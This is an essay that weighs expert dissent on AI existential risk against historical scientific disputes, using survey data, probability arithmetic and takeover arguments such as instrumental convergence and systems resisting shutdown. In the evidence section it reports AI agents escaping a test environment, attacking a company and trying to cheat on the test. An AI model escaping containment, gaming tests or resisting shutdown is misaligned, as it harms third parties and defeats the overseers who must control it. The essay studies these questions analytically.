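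Alexander distinguishes experts who have rejected a claim from experts who have never looked at it, and this distinction is much better than the test he built on it. As an example of the second kind, he mentions a very small 1996 study in which choline, a nutrient, seemed to help patients with a hard-to-treat form of bipolar disorder. Other papers had cited it 110 times, but he found no follow-up studies. The lack of follow-up means only that experts have not yet supplied any evidence against choline, which is no reason to believe it works. An outsider can sometimes discover that experts haven't looked at a claim by asking them what they have read.

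### Credentials and prizes

*Distinguishing Science from Pseudoscience*, an essay on a University of Texas physics site, warns that scientists who plunge into a field they know little about almost always end up doing pseudoscience. By contrast, *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) argues that outsiders can offer explanations insiders have not considered, because they bring theories and methods from elsewhere. Both could be right, since outsiders may have more original ideas than specialists and also be wrong more often.

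Wegener was a meteorologist with no training in geology, though he knew a great deal about ancient climates. Marshall was still a trainee. Duesberg, Fleischmann and Pons had excellent credentials and were wrong. Credentials help false claims become famous, so a collection of famous cases makes experts look worse than they are. It would be a mistake to conclude from such cases that credentials are a bad sign. If an unknown chemist had announced cold fusion, few laboratories would have tried to repeat it, and historians would not remember the claim.

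The same goes for Nobel laureates who later backed false or very doubtful claims. Josephson, who backed claims of the paranormal, is one example. Gradowski names Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV, as a supporter of non-viral theories of AIDS. But Montagnier's best-known proposal was that HIV needs help from another microbe, a much milder claim than Duesberg's. A commenter under Aaronson's post adds Linus Pauling, who believed vitamin C could cure cancer. The commenter also mentions Lynn Margulis, who never won a Nobel Prize but was right about the bacterial origin of parts of our cells, and who later sided with people who deny that HIV causes AIDS.

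Laureates can be just as wrong when they defend the accepted view. When Daniel Shechtman discovered quasicrystals, solids whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats, Pauling said there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists". Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery. Gradowski remarks that Langmuir, also a laureate, was apparently not immune to the "pathological science" he named.

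These examples don't show that laureates are wrong more often than other scientists. Laureates' mistakes get more publicity, and speculating is less risky for them because they have secure jobs and established reputations. A prize is evidence of good judgment about the work it rewarded, but it is weaker evidence about a neighbouring subject, and it adds very little if the laureate contradicts specialists who have prizes of their own.

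### Six dissenters after five years

A fair test of these signs must use only what people could have known at the time, so the table scores six challenges as they stood about five years after each began. A plus favours the dissenter, a minus counts against them, and a question mark means the evidence was mixed or hard to interpret.

| Challenge | Conduct | Claim | Evidence | Field's response | Right? |
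|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wegener, 1915–1920 | + Published his evidence for others to check | − Forces far too weak | ? Little new evidence | ? Little international debate yet | Yes |
| Prusiner, 1982–1987 | + Looked for genes that would refute him | − No known way for a protein to multiply | + Animals' own DNA held the gene for the protein | ? Some scientists joined in, others called it heresy | Yes |
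| Fleischmann and Pons, 1989–1994 | − Announced the result without the details | − Far too few neutrons | − Careful attempts to repeat it failed | − Most physicists had given up on it | No |
| Lysenko, 1935–1940 | − Denounced an opponent to the government | − Contradicted genetics | − Seed treatment barely raised yields | ? Disagreement was dangerous | No |
| Marshall, 1984–1989 | + Tested his idea on patients | + Bacteria often cause inflammation | + Fewer ulcers returned once the bacteria were gone | ? Others confirmed the bacteria, but many specialists doubted they caused ulcers | Yes |
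| Duesberg, 1987–1992 | + Argued openly in journals | ? Fitted other retroviruses but not the transfusion cases | − Investigators kept finding donors with HIV | − Nearly all AIDS researchers disagreed | No |

If each plus counts as 1 and each minus as −1, Marshall scores 3, Prusiner 1, Wegener 0, Duesberg −1, Lysenko −3, and Fleischmann and Pons −4. The three who were right score higher than those who were wrong. The evidence column works best because it never points the wrong way, though it doesn't help classify Wegener. The claim column points the wrong way for Wegener and Prusiner, and the conduct column does so for Duesberg.

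This is much less impressive than it looks, because anyone filling in the table today knows how the disputes ended. Small changes to the marks can also reverse the order. A critic in 1920 might have put a question mark against Wegener's conduct, arguing that he started with his answer and then looked for support. An admirer of Duesberg in 1992 might have given his claim a plus, because what he said about retroviruses was largely standard biology. Duesberg would then score 0 and Wegener −1.

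The starting date also affects the score. Lysenko's row starts with his general theory of heredity. If it started with his work on chilling seeds in the late 1920s, he would be scored as of about 1933, when he had a sound observation, praise from Vavilov and a government using his method.

### How much three markers are worth

Even good markers may not be enough to make an unlikely claim believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 challengers is right. Suppose also that relevant training, a professional writing style and a paper in a journal each appear in 50% of the challengers who are right and 10% of those who are wrong. Each marker then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the markers are independent within each group, a challenger who has all three has odds of

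1/999 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/999

which is a probability of about 11%. That would be a large rise from 0.1%.

But these markers are not independent. People with scientific training learn how to write papers and where to send them, so someone with the first marker will probably have the others, right or wrong. Suppose that among trained challengers, 80% of those who are right and 60% of those who are wrong have a professional style. Among those with both markers, suppose that 90% of the right and 80% of the wrong have published a paper. The odds become

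1/999 × 5 × (80/60) × (90/80) = 7.5/999

or a probability of about 0.7%. The markers are the same and each still has a ratio of 5 by itself, but treating them as independent made the challenger look 15 times more likely to be right.

Scientists also use overlapping markers when they judge papers by their appearance. Collins asked gravitational wave researchers why they had ignored a published paper that questioned the basis of their work. They said, among other things, that the style was wrong, that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the author had achieved little. These reasons largely reflect the author's being an outsider, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent signs would be.

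A marker from a separate source provides stronger evidence. Suppose an independent laboratory reproduces the effect, and such replications happen 20 times as often when a challenger is right as when they are wrong, whatever their training. The odds that the challenger is right then rise from 7.5/999 to 150/999, a probability of about 13%.

Scope can cause a similar mistake. A whole-field challenge, by definition, conflicts with much of what the field accepts. A prior based on the record of such challenges already reflects that conflict, so counting the conflict again as a sign of a crank would make the challenge look less likely to be right than it is.

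### Measuring the ratios

None of the lists gives figures for how much more often cranks show each sign than mavericks do, and nobody seems to have measured this on a sample that was not chosen by outcome. Gardner, Langmuir, Baez and Park describe people they thought were wrong, but don't report how often people who turned out to be right did the same things. Collins and colleagues studied the present-day fringe, so they could not compare the people they met with dissenters whom later evidence had vindicated.

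A proper study of these signs would need a full record of what people submitted to journals, as would a fair count of successful challenges. With an archive several decades old, researchers would not have to wait to see which challenges succeeded. The archive would have to include rejected papers, because screening can hide a sign's value. *Automating the Horae* (2016) examines how arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before publication, screens unorthodox submissions partly by their language and style. Papers that had passed such a screen would all be written in much the same way, so style would look useless in a sample of them even if it had been a good sign among the original submissions.

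Specialists would first decide which challenges later evidence had supported. Other people, who did not know the results, would then score the markers using only material from the first five years of each challenge, with names removed. The study would have to leave out famous cases such as Wegener's, which the scorers would recognise even without names.

If 1 challenge in 1,000 is right, an archive of 50,000 would contain about 50 correct ones. Scorers could compare those 50 with a random 500 of the others instead of reading the whole archive, because a likelihood ratio depends only on how common a marker is within each group. The estimates would still be rough. If half of the 50 had a marker, the true share could easily be anywhere from 36% to 64%.

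The researchers should also record how often the markers occur together. They would need to choose markers using half the cases and test them on the other half, because with dozens of candidates and only 50 successes, some markers would appear to work by chance.

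## AI risk dissent set against the record

Around 2007, there was hardly any expert opinion on AI risk to dissent from, because most AI researchers had never considered the question, as Scott Alexander found.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe some people as worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. They sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, while people in ordinary technical research gave about 7%. Researchers who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

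In 2015 Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that many more AI researchers had become interested in AI risk. He expected textbooks to credit Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, with discovering the risk, and to dismiss the amateurs who had raised it earlier as "weird guys in Berkeley". Two years later, in *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, he wrote that nobody could claim a consensus for or against Bostrom's theories. He saw the change in researchers' views as another example of scientists coming round to a strange idea within about ten years. But it shows only that researchers had begun to take Bostrom seriously, since no later evidence had proved him right.

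### What researchers say in surveys

The best record of opinion since then comes from four surveys by AI Impacts, a research project, of people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The last column gives the year by which respondents thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

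| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Even chance of machines doing every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The question's wording changed between surveys. The first two medians, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, are for the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run effect on humanity, with extinction as the example. The 2023 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their mean answer was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

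The 2024 survey asked that question again. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Over three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%. About half of the researchers (51%) gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter gave 1% or less, according to the quartiles in Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

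Nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. The true share giving at least 10% would be about one in 20 if all of them would have answered below 10%, and about 19 in 20 if all of them would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the bias could run in either direction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The journal version of the 2023 paper says that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but AI Impacts could not check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions. It also thinks that its 2024 sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

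The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2098. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, presents this as evidence that most of them aren't concerned about extinction. But people can think there is a 10% chance of a disaster and still worry more about something they see every day, so the result doesn't contradict AI Impacts' survey. In that survey, 83% of researchers found it substantially or extremely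 concerning that AI makes false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

The answer depends even more on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's answers to a similar question averaged 50.5% before the discussion. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) describes putting the 2023 question to 241 AI models. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement with the researchers is not an independent opinion.

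### How much the experts have read

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine learning papers. Of the 111 who replied (about 10%), 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both statements.

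Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, which people could turn off if they misbehaved. Others expected advanced systems to act as agents and develop a drive to preserve themselves. Those with the "tool" view knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same subgoals. A system built to cure a disease and one built to win at chess would both do better if nobody switched them off.

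Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. Field had respondents read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or other technologies, and it barely changed their minds. A few minutes' reading is not a thorough test, but it should have had a noticeable effect if his explanation were right.

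His survey does show that expertise in building AI systems differs from expertise in whether they are dangerous. A computer vision specialist who answers "10%" may have thought about the question for years or for a minute. The AI Impacts medians therefore carry less authority than the near-unanimous view of AIDS researchers that HIV causes AIDS.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make such worries easier to voice. The statement gives no probability, so one signatory could have put the risk at 1% and another at 90%.

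By the summer of 2026, more than 1,250 AI researchers, including staff and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes the letter as a plea to slow down, but the passages it quotes are milder. They say that the world may need the option to buy time and lacks the tools to do so.

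Individual warnings became blunter in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

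Such estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the risk at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Elsewhere he has given odds above 50% as his independent assessment, without giving a date. He could hold both views, since a longer period allows more risk and an independent assessment leaves out the views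 of colleagues who disagree.

Irving's figure comes from interviews with people who aren't a representative sample. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that conducted the interviews, admits that it approached people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented (SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

In a more recent poll, the technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and about 10% expected an extremely negative effect. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving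 systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably describes the same poll, says that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. With 103 people, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points even in a random sample.

### Three different claims

People who argue about "AI risk" are often defending different claims, and the meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The claims below are about extinction or something close to it.

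The mildest claim is that a catastrophe is a serious possibility, with a chance of perhaps 10%. Judged by the surveys, this is no longer dissent, because 10% is the median answer. The claim is also narrow, because if it is right, researchers will have to change their priorities but can keep everything they know about training neural networks. The strongest argument for it is that a probability close to zero is hard to justify when so little is known. Companies cannot tell what goals a system has by examining it after training, and nobody has experience of controlling something more intelligent than people.

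Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that superintelligence built with present methods will almost certainly kill everyone. They see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, and they argue that the goals a system gets from training will no longer matter once it can rewrite itself. They also argue that engineers can't inspect a system's plans and correct them, because these networks are grown instead of designed. Finally, they appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give such a system a reason to stop people from interfering.

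Nearly three-quarters of the 2024 respondents gave less than a 25% chance of catastrophe, so near-certainty looks like an extreme minority view. The comparison is inexact because the survey asked what will happen overall, while Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence in a certain way. A respondent who saw a 40% chance that somebody would build it that way, and a 95% chance of disaster if so, would have answered 38%.

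Their claim is also narrower than it may seem. It would overturn the field's plans, since companies would have to stop what they are doing, but it would overturn few established results. It mainly conflicts with the expectation that engineers can fix problems as they come up.

Yann LeCun and others think the risk is negligible. Field describes LeCun's estimate as effectively zero and cites a post in which LeCun puts it below 1%. About a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less, so more survey respondents agree with him than with Yudkowsky and Soares. His claim changes almost nothing in machine learning, but it challenges the whole field of AI safety research because it implies that the field's main problem barely exists.

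Field's respondents set out the case for this view. One wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own, and another that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI at all. A third objected to extrapolating from graphs, writing that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest meaningful length in physics. The best version of the argument is that disaster requires several things to go wrong, and that engineers will have many chances to notice a problem and switch the system off.

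Both extreme claims need more than a plausible story. Suppose that, once somebody has built a superintelligence, disaster takes three further steps: it has goals that people didn't intend, those goals lead it to act against people, and it succeeds. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

A 95% risk would require each of the three steps to have a chance of more than 98%. If building the system counts as a fourth step, an overall risk below 1% would require each step to have a chance of no more than about 32%. Each chance has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A system clever enough to hide its goals would probably also be hard to defeat, so someone who thinks each step unlikely by itself can easily underestimate the overall risk.

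### Is AI like alchemy?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the division among experts is a sign of an immature field, at a stage like alchemy. They say that roughly all the scientists on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, while Hinton, Bengio and LeCun can't agree about superintelligence.

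They add that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because a bomb requires detailed understanding. AI is different because companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them. The page's analogy is physicists who "grow" larger and larger bombs while arguing about how the bombs work.

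The comparison with the Manhattan Project is unfair. Everyone agrees that a war fought with thermonuclear weapons would be terrible, because the weapons exist to destroy cities. Likewise, most AI researchers would presumably agree that a hostile superintelligence would be dangerous. They disagree about whether anyone will build one and whether it would be hostile. Experts in mature fields also disagree about forecasts of that kind, as the economists did about the minimum wage.

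Still, the point about growing systems without understanding them is a good one, and it weakens the reassurance an outsider might take from LeCun. Experts in a mature field like bridge engineering can say that a bridge will stand because they have a tested theory of bridges, but nobody has a theory like that for superintelligence.

But the lack of a theory also weakens confident predictions of doom, because if nobody understands how training gives a system its goals, neither do Yudkowsky and Soares. A doctoral student who studies these risks is far less certain in *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*. He gives between 5% and 95% for AI reaching the human level at the relevant tasks within 10 to 40 years, and between 0.1% and 95% for permanent catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, puts the overall chance between one in 20,000 and about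 90%.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that ignorance sometimes justifies confidence. An alchemist who had no idea how to make gold could safely predict that a random mixture would not produce gold, because very few mixtures would. If only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, a company that can't choose its system's goals will almost certainly give it incompatible ones.

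This is their best answer, but it assumes that training is like mixing chemicals at random. Training has already found programs that do things only a tiny share of possible programs could do, such as recognising a face, although nobody can write down the rules they use. People dispute whether it can find safe goals in the same way, because a system might only learn to look safe during testing. The field's immaturity is therefore a strong reason to take the risk seriously, but a much weaker reason to be nearly certain of disaster.

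### The same signs for each side

The signs people use to tell cranks from mavericks were hard to apply even to disputes that had ended. The table applies them to the dispute over AI risk, using the same four groups and marks as for the six historical challenges.

| Sign | Serious possibility | Nearly certain | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | + Hinton admits that nobody knows how to calculate the risk | ? They answer objections publicly but say that critics offer little argument | ? Some give reasons, but many have read little of the other side's work |
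| Claim | + Conflicts with no established result | ? Needs every step to be almost sure | ? Needs the steps to be unlikely even when taken together |
| Evidence | + AI agents have attacked a real company | ? The attack was far from a bid to kill anyone | − The same attack makes AI look less like a passive tool |
| Field's response | + Half of those surveyed give it at least 10% | − Nearly three-quarters give less than 25% | ? About a quarter give 1% or less |

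The evidence row refers mainly to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The incident counts against the idea that AI systems simply do what their owners want. But the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test worked so that they could cheat on it, and they showed no sign of aiming to harm humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an international scientific report published this year concluded that present systems are incapable of making humanity lose control.

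Survey evidence also counts against the sceptics' argument that superhuman AI is too far away to worry about. In Field's survey, 42% agreed with that argument. But over eight years, AI Impacts' respondents moved their date for machines doing every task from 2061 to 2042. In October 2026, 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AI at the level of a well-trained person already existed. Sceptics can still argue that such systems will be safe, but "too far away" is now a poor reason to ignore them.

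The moderate claim gets the best marks partly because it is so vague. A forecaster who says it might rain tomorrow is rarely proved wrong, and calling something "a serious possibility" is nearly as safe. The marks are a reason to distrust great confidence on either side, but they don't help much in choosing between a 3% risk and a 30% risk.

Other familiar signs don't distinguish the two sides. Each includes a Turing Award winner, and each takes its case directly to the public through books, open letters and social media. The early advocates of AI risk worked in some isolation from the AI research community, and in 2007 Martin Gardner would have counted that against them, but their concerns now appear in the field's journals and surveys.

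### Which past disputes it resembles

An outsider could place the warning about AI in at least three classes of past dispute, and each gives a different starting point for judging it. The warning could be a theory that experts have rejected, like cold fusion and the ideas in thousands of forgotten manuscripts. It could be a warning of harm, like Lidia Morawska's about airborne COVID, or part of a dispute among experts who haven't made up their minds.

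The figures below are invented. In them, an outsider starts with the prior for each class and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

| Class | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected theory | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Warning of harm | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Open dispute | 1 in 2 | 91% |

All three outsiders have seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly from it, yet one would hardly think about the danger again and another would be almost sure of it. When there is no decisive evidence, as in this dispute, the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

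AI risk is a poor fit for the class of rejected theories. Experts have to examine a theory before they can reject it, and in 2007 they hadn't examined this one. More of them now have a view, and half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey give the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. The surveys don't show the kind of consensus that would justify treating AI risk like cold fusion. The sceptics' view doesn't belong in the class either, since a quarter of researchers more or less agree with it.

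Warnings of harm are a better match for the subject, but nobody has a usable success rate for them. Morawska's group was right, while Peter Duesberg was wrong when he warned that AZT was causing AIDS. Counting more cases would not fully solve the problem, because a warning that leads people to prevent the harm looks like a false alarm afterwards. If 20 warnings in 100 are correct and people prevent the harm in 15 of those cases, a historian who looked only for disasters would count five correct warnings.

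The record can't be used to judge warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. Every past prediction of extinction on any list must be either wrong or still open, whether such warnings were usually foolish or were usually reasonable and humanity got lucky. Warnings about smaller disasters avoid this problem, but they may be a poor guide to larger ones.

Current opinion on AI risk is best described as an open dispute, but that doesn't make the odds even. Two sides can disagree about whether a risk is 1% or 20%, and an outsider who splits the difference would still land well below 50%. The surveys would be a more sensible starting point than even odds, with allowance for the nine in ten who didn't reply and the many who haven't studied the question.

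The class a dissent belongs to also depends on what it claims. "AI might cause a catastrophe" is one side of an open dispute, but "superintelligence built with present methods will kill everyone" is a confident forecast of something that has never happened. The forecast that advanced AI will stay under control is too. Experts have little experience of making either kind of forecast and finding out whether they were right.

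### Forecasts that can't wait for a test

Most of the historical disputes ended because somebody ran a test that others could repeat, such as the relapse trials for ulcers. Nobody could repeat a test of AI risk that ended in extinction, and a test that ended well may do little to resolve the dispute.

Suppose that one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036, another gives 0.1%, and an outsider thinks them equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the likelihood ratio in the sceptic's favour is

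0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11

The outsider's confidence in the sceptic should rise only from 50% to about 53%. Survival would be much stronger evidence against someone who had put the chance of extinction at 95%, with a likelihood ratio of about 20. But Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction only if somebody builds superintelligence, so if nobody has by 2036, their claim will still be untested.

Outsiders can still ask for smaller predictions. Axios lists abilities that AI would need before it could escape human control, including planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. Researchers can measure all of these. If LeCun and Yudkowsky each predicted what such tests would find over the next two years, outsiders could learn more from their records than from their reputations, as they can from Huw Price's lost bet on cold fusion. Such tests can't show what a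 system much more capable than people would do, so either side could lose some bets and still keep its main claim.

Financial interests on every side make the dispute harder to judge. Companies profit from building AI, and safety researchers are paid to study its dangers. Some people suspect that talk of extinction is marketing for a powerful product, which Coxon denied when he resigned. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

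Field's survey results look like what self-interest would produce. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry researchers averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. But people also choose jobs that suit their beliefs, and the survey included at most about ten safety researchers. An employee who gives up a well-paid job to warn people is more likely to be sincere, though not necessarily right.

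People can decide what to do about AI risk before the argument is settled. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. LeCun's "below 1%" differs greatly from zero in practice, because even a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly argued that a 2% risk of extinction and a 17% risk call for much the same policies.

The size of a predicted harm is not enough to justify government action, because anyone can predict the end of the world. AI risk is different because a large share of the relevant researchers give it more than a negligible chance, and because some of the early steps, such as agents attacking a company without being told to, have already happened.

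A small probability also doesn't determine which precaution to take. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more work on AI safety. But when asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. A safety test that delays a new model by a month could be worth the delay even if the risk is one in 1,000. Stopping development for ten years needs a much stronger case, because people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.
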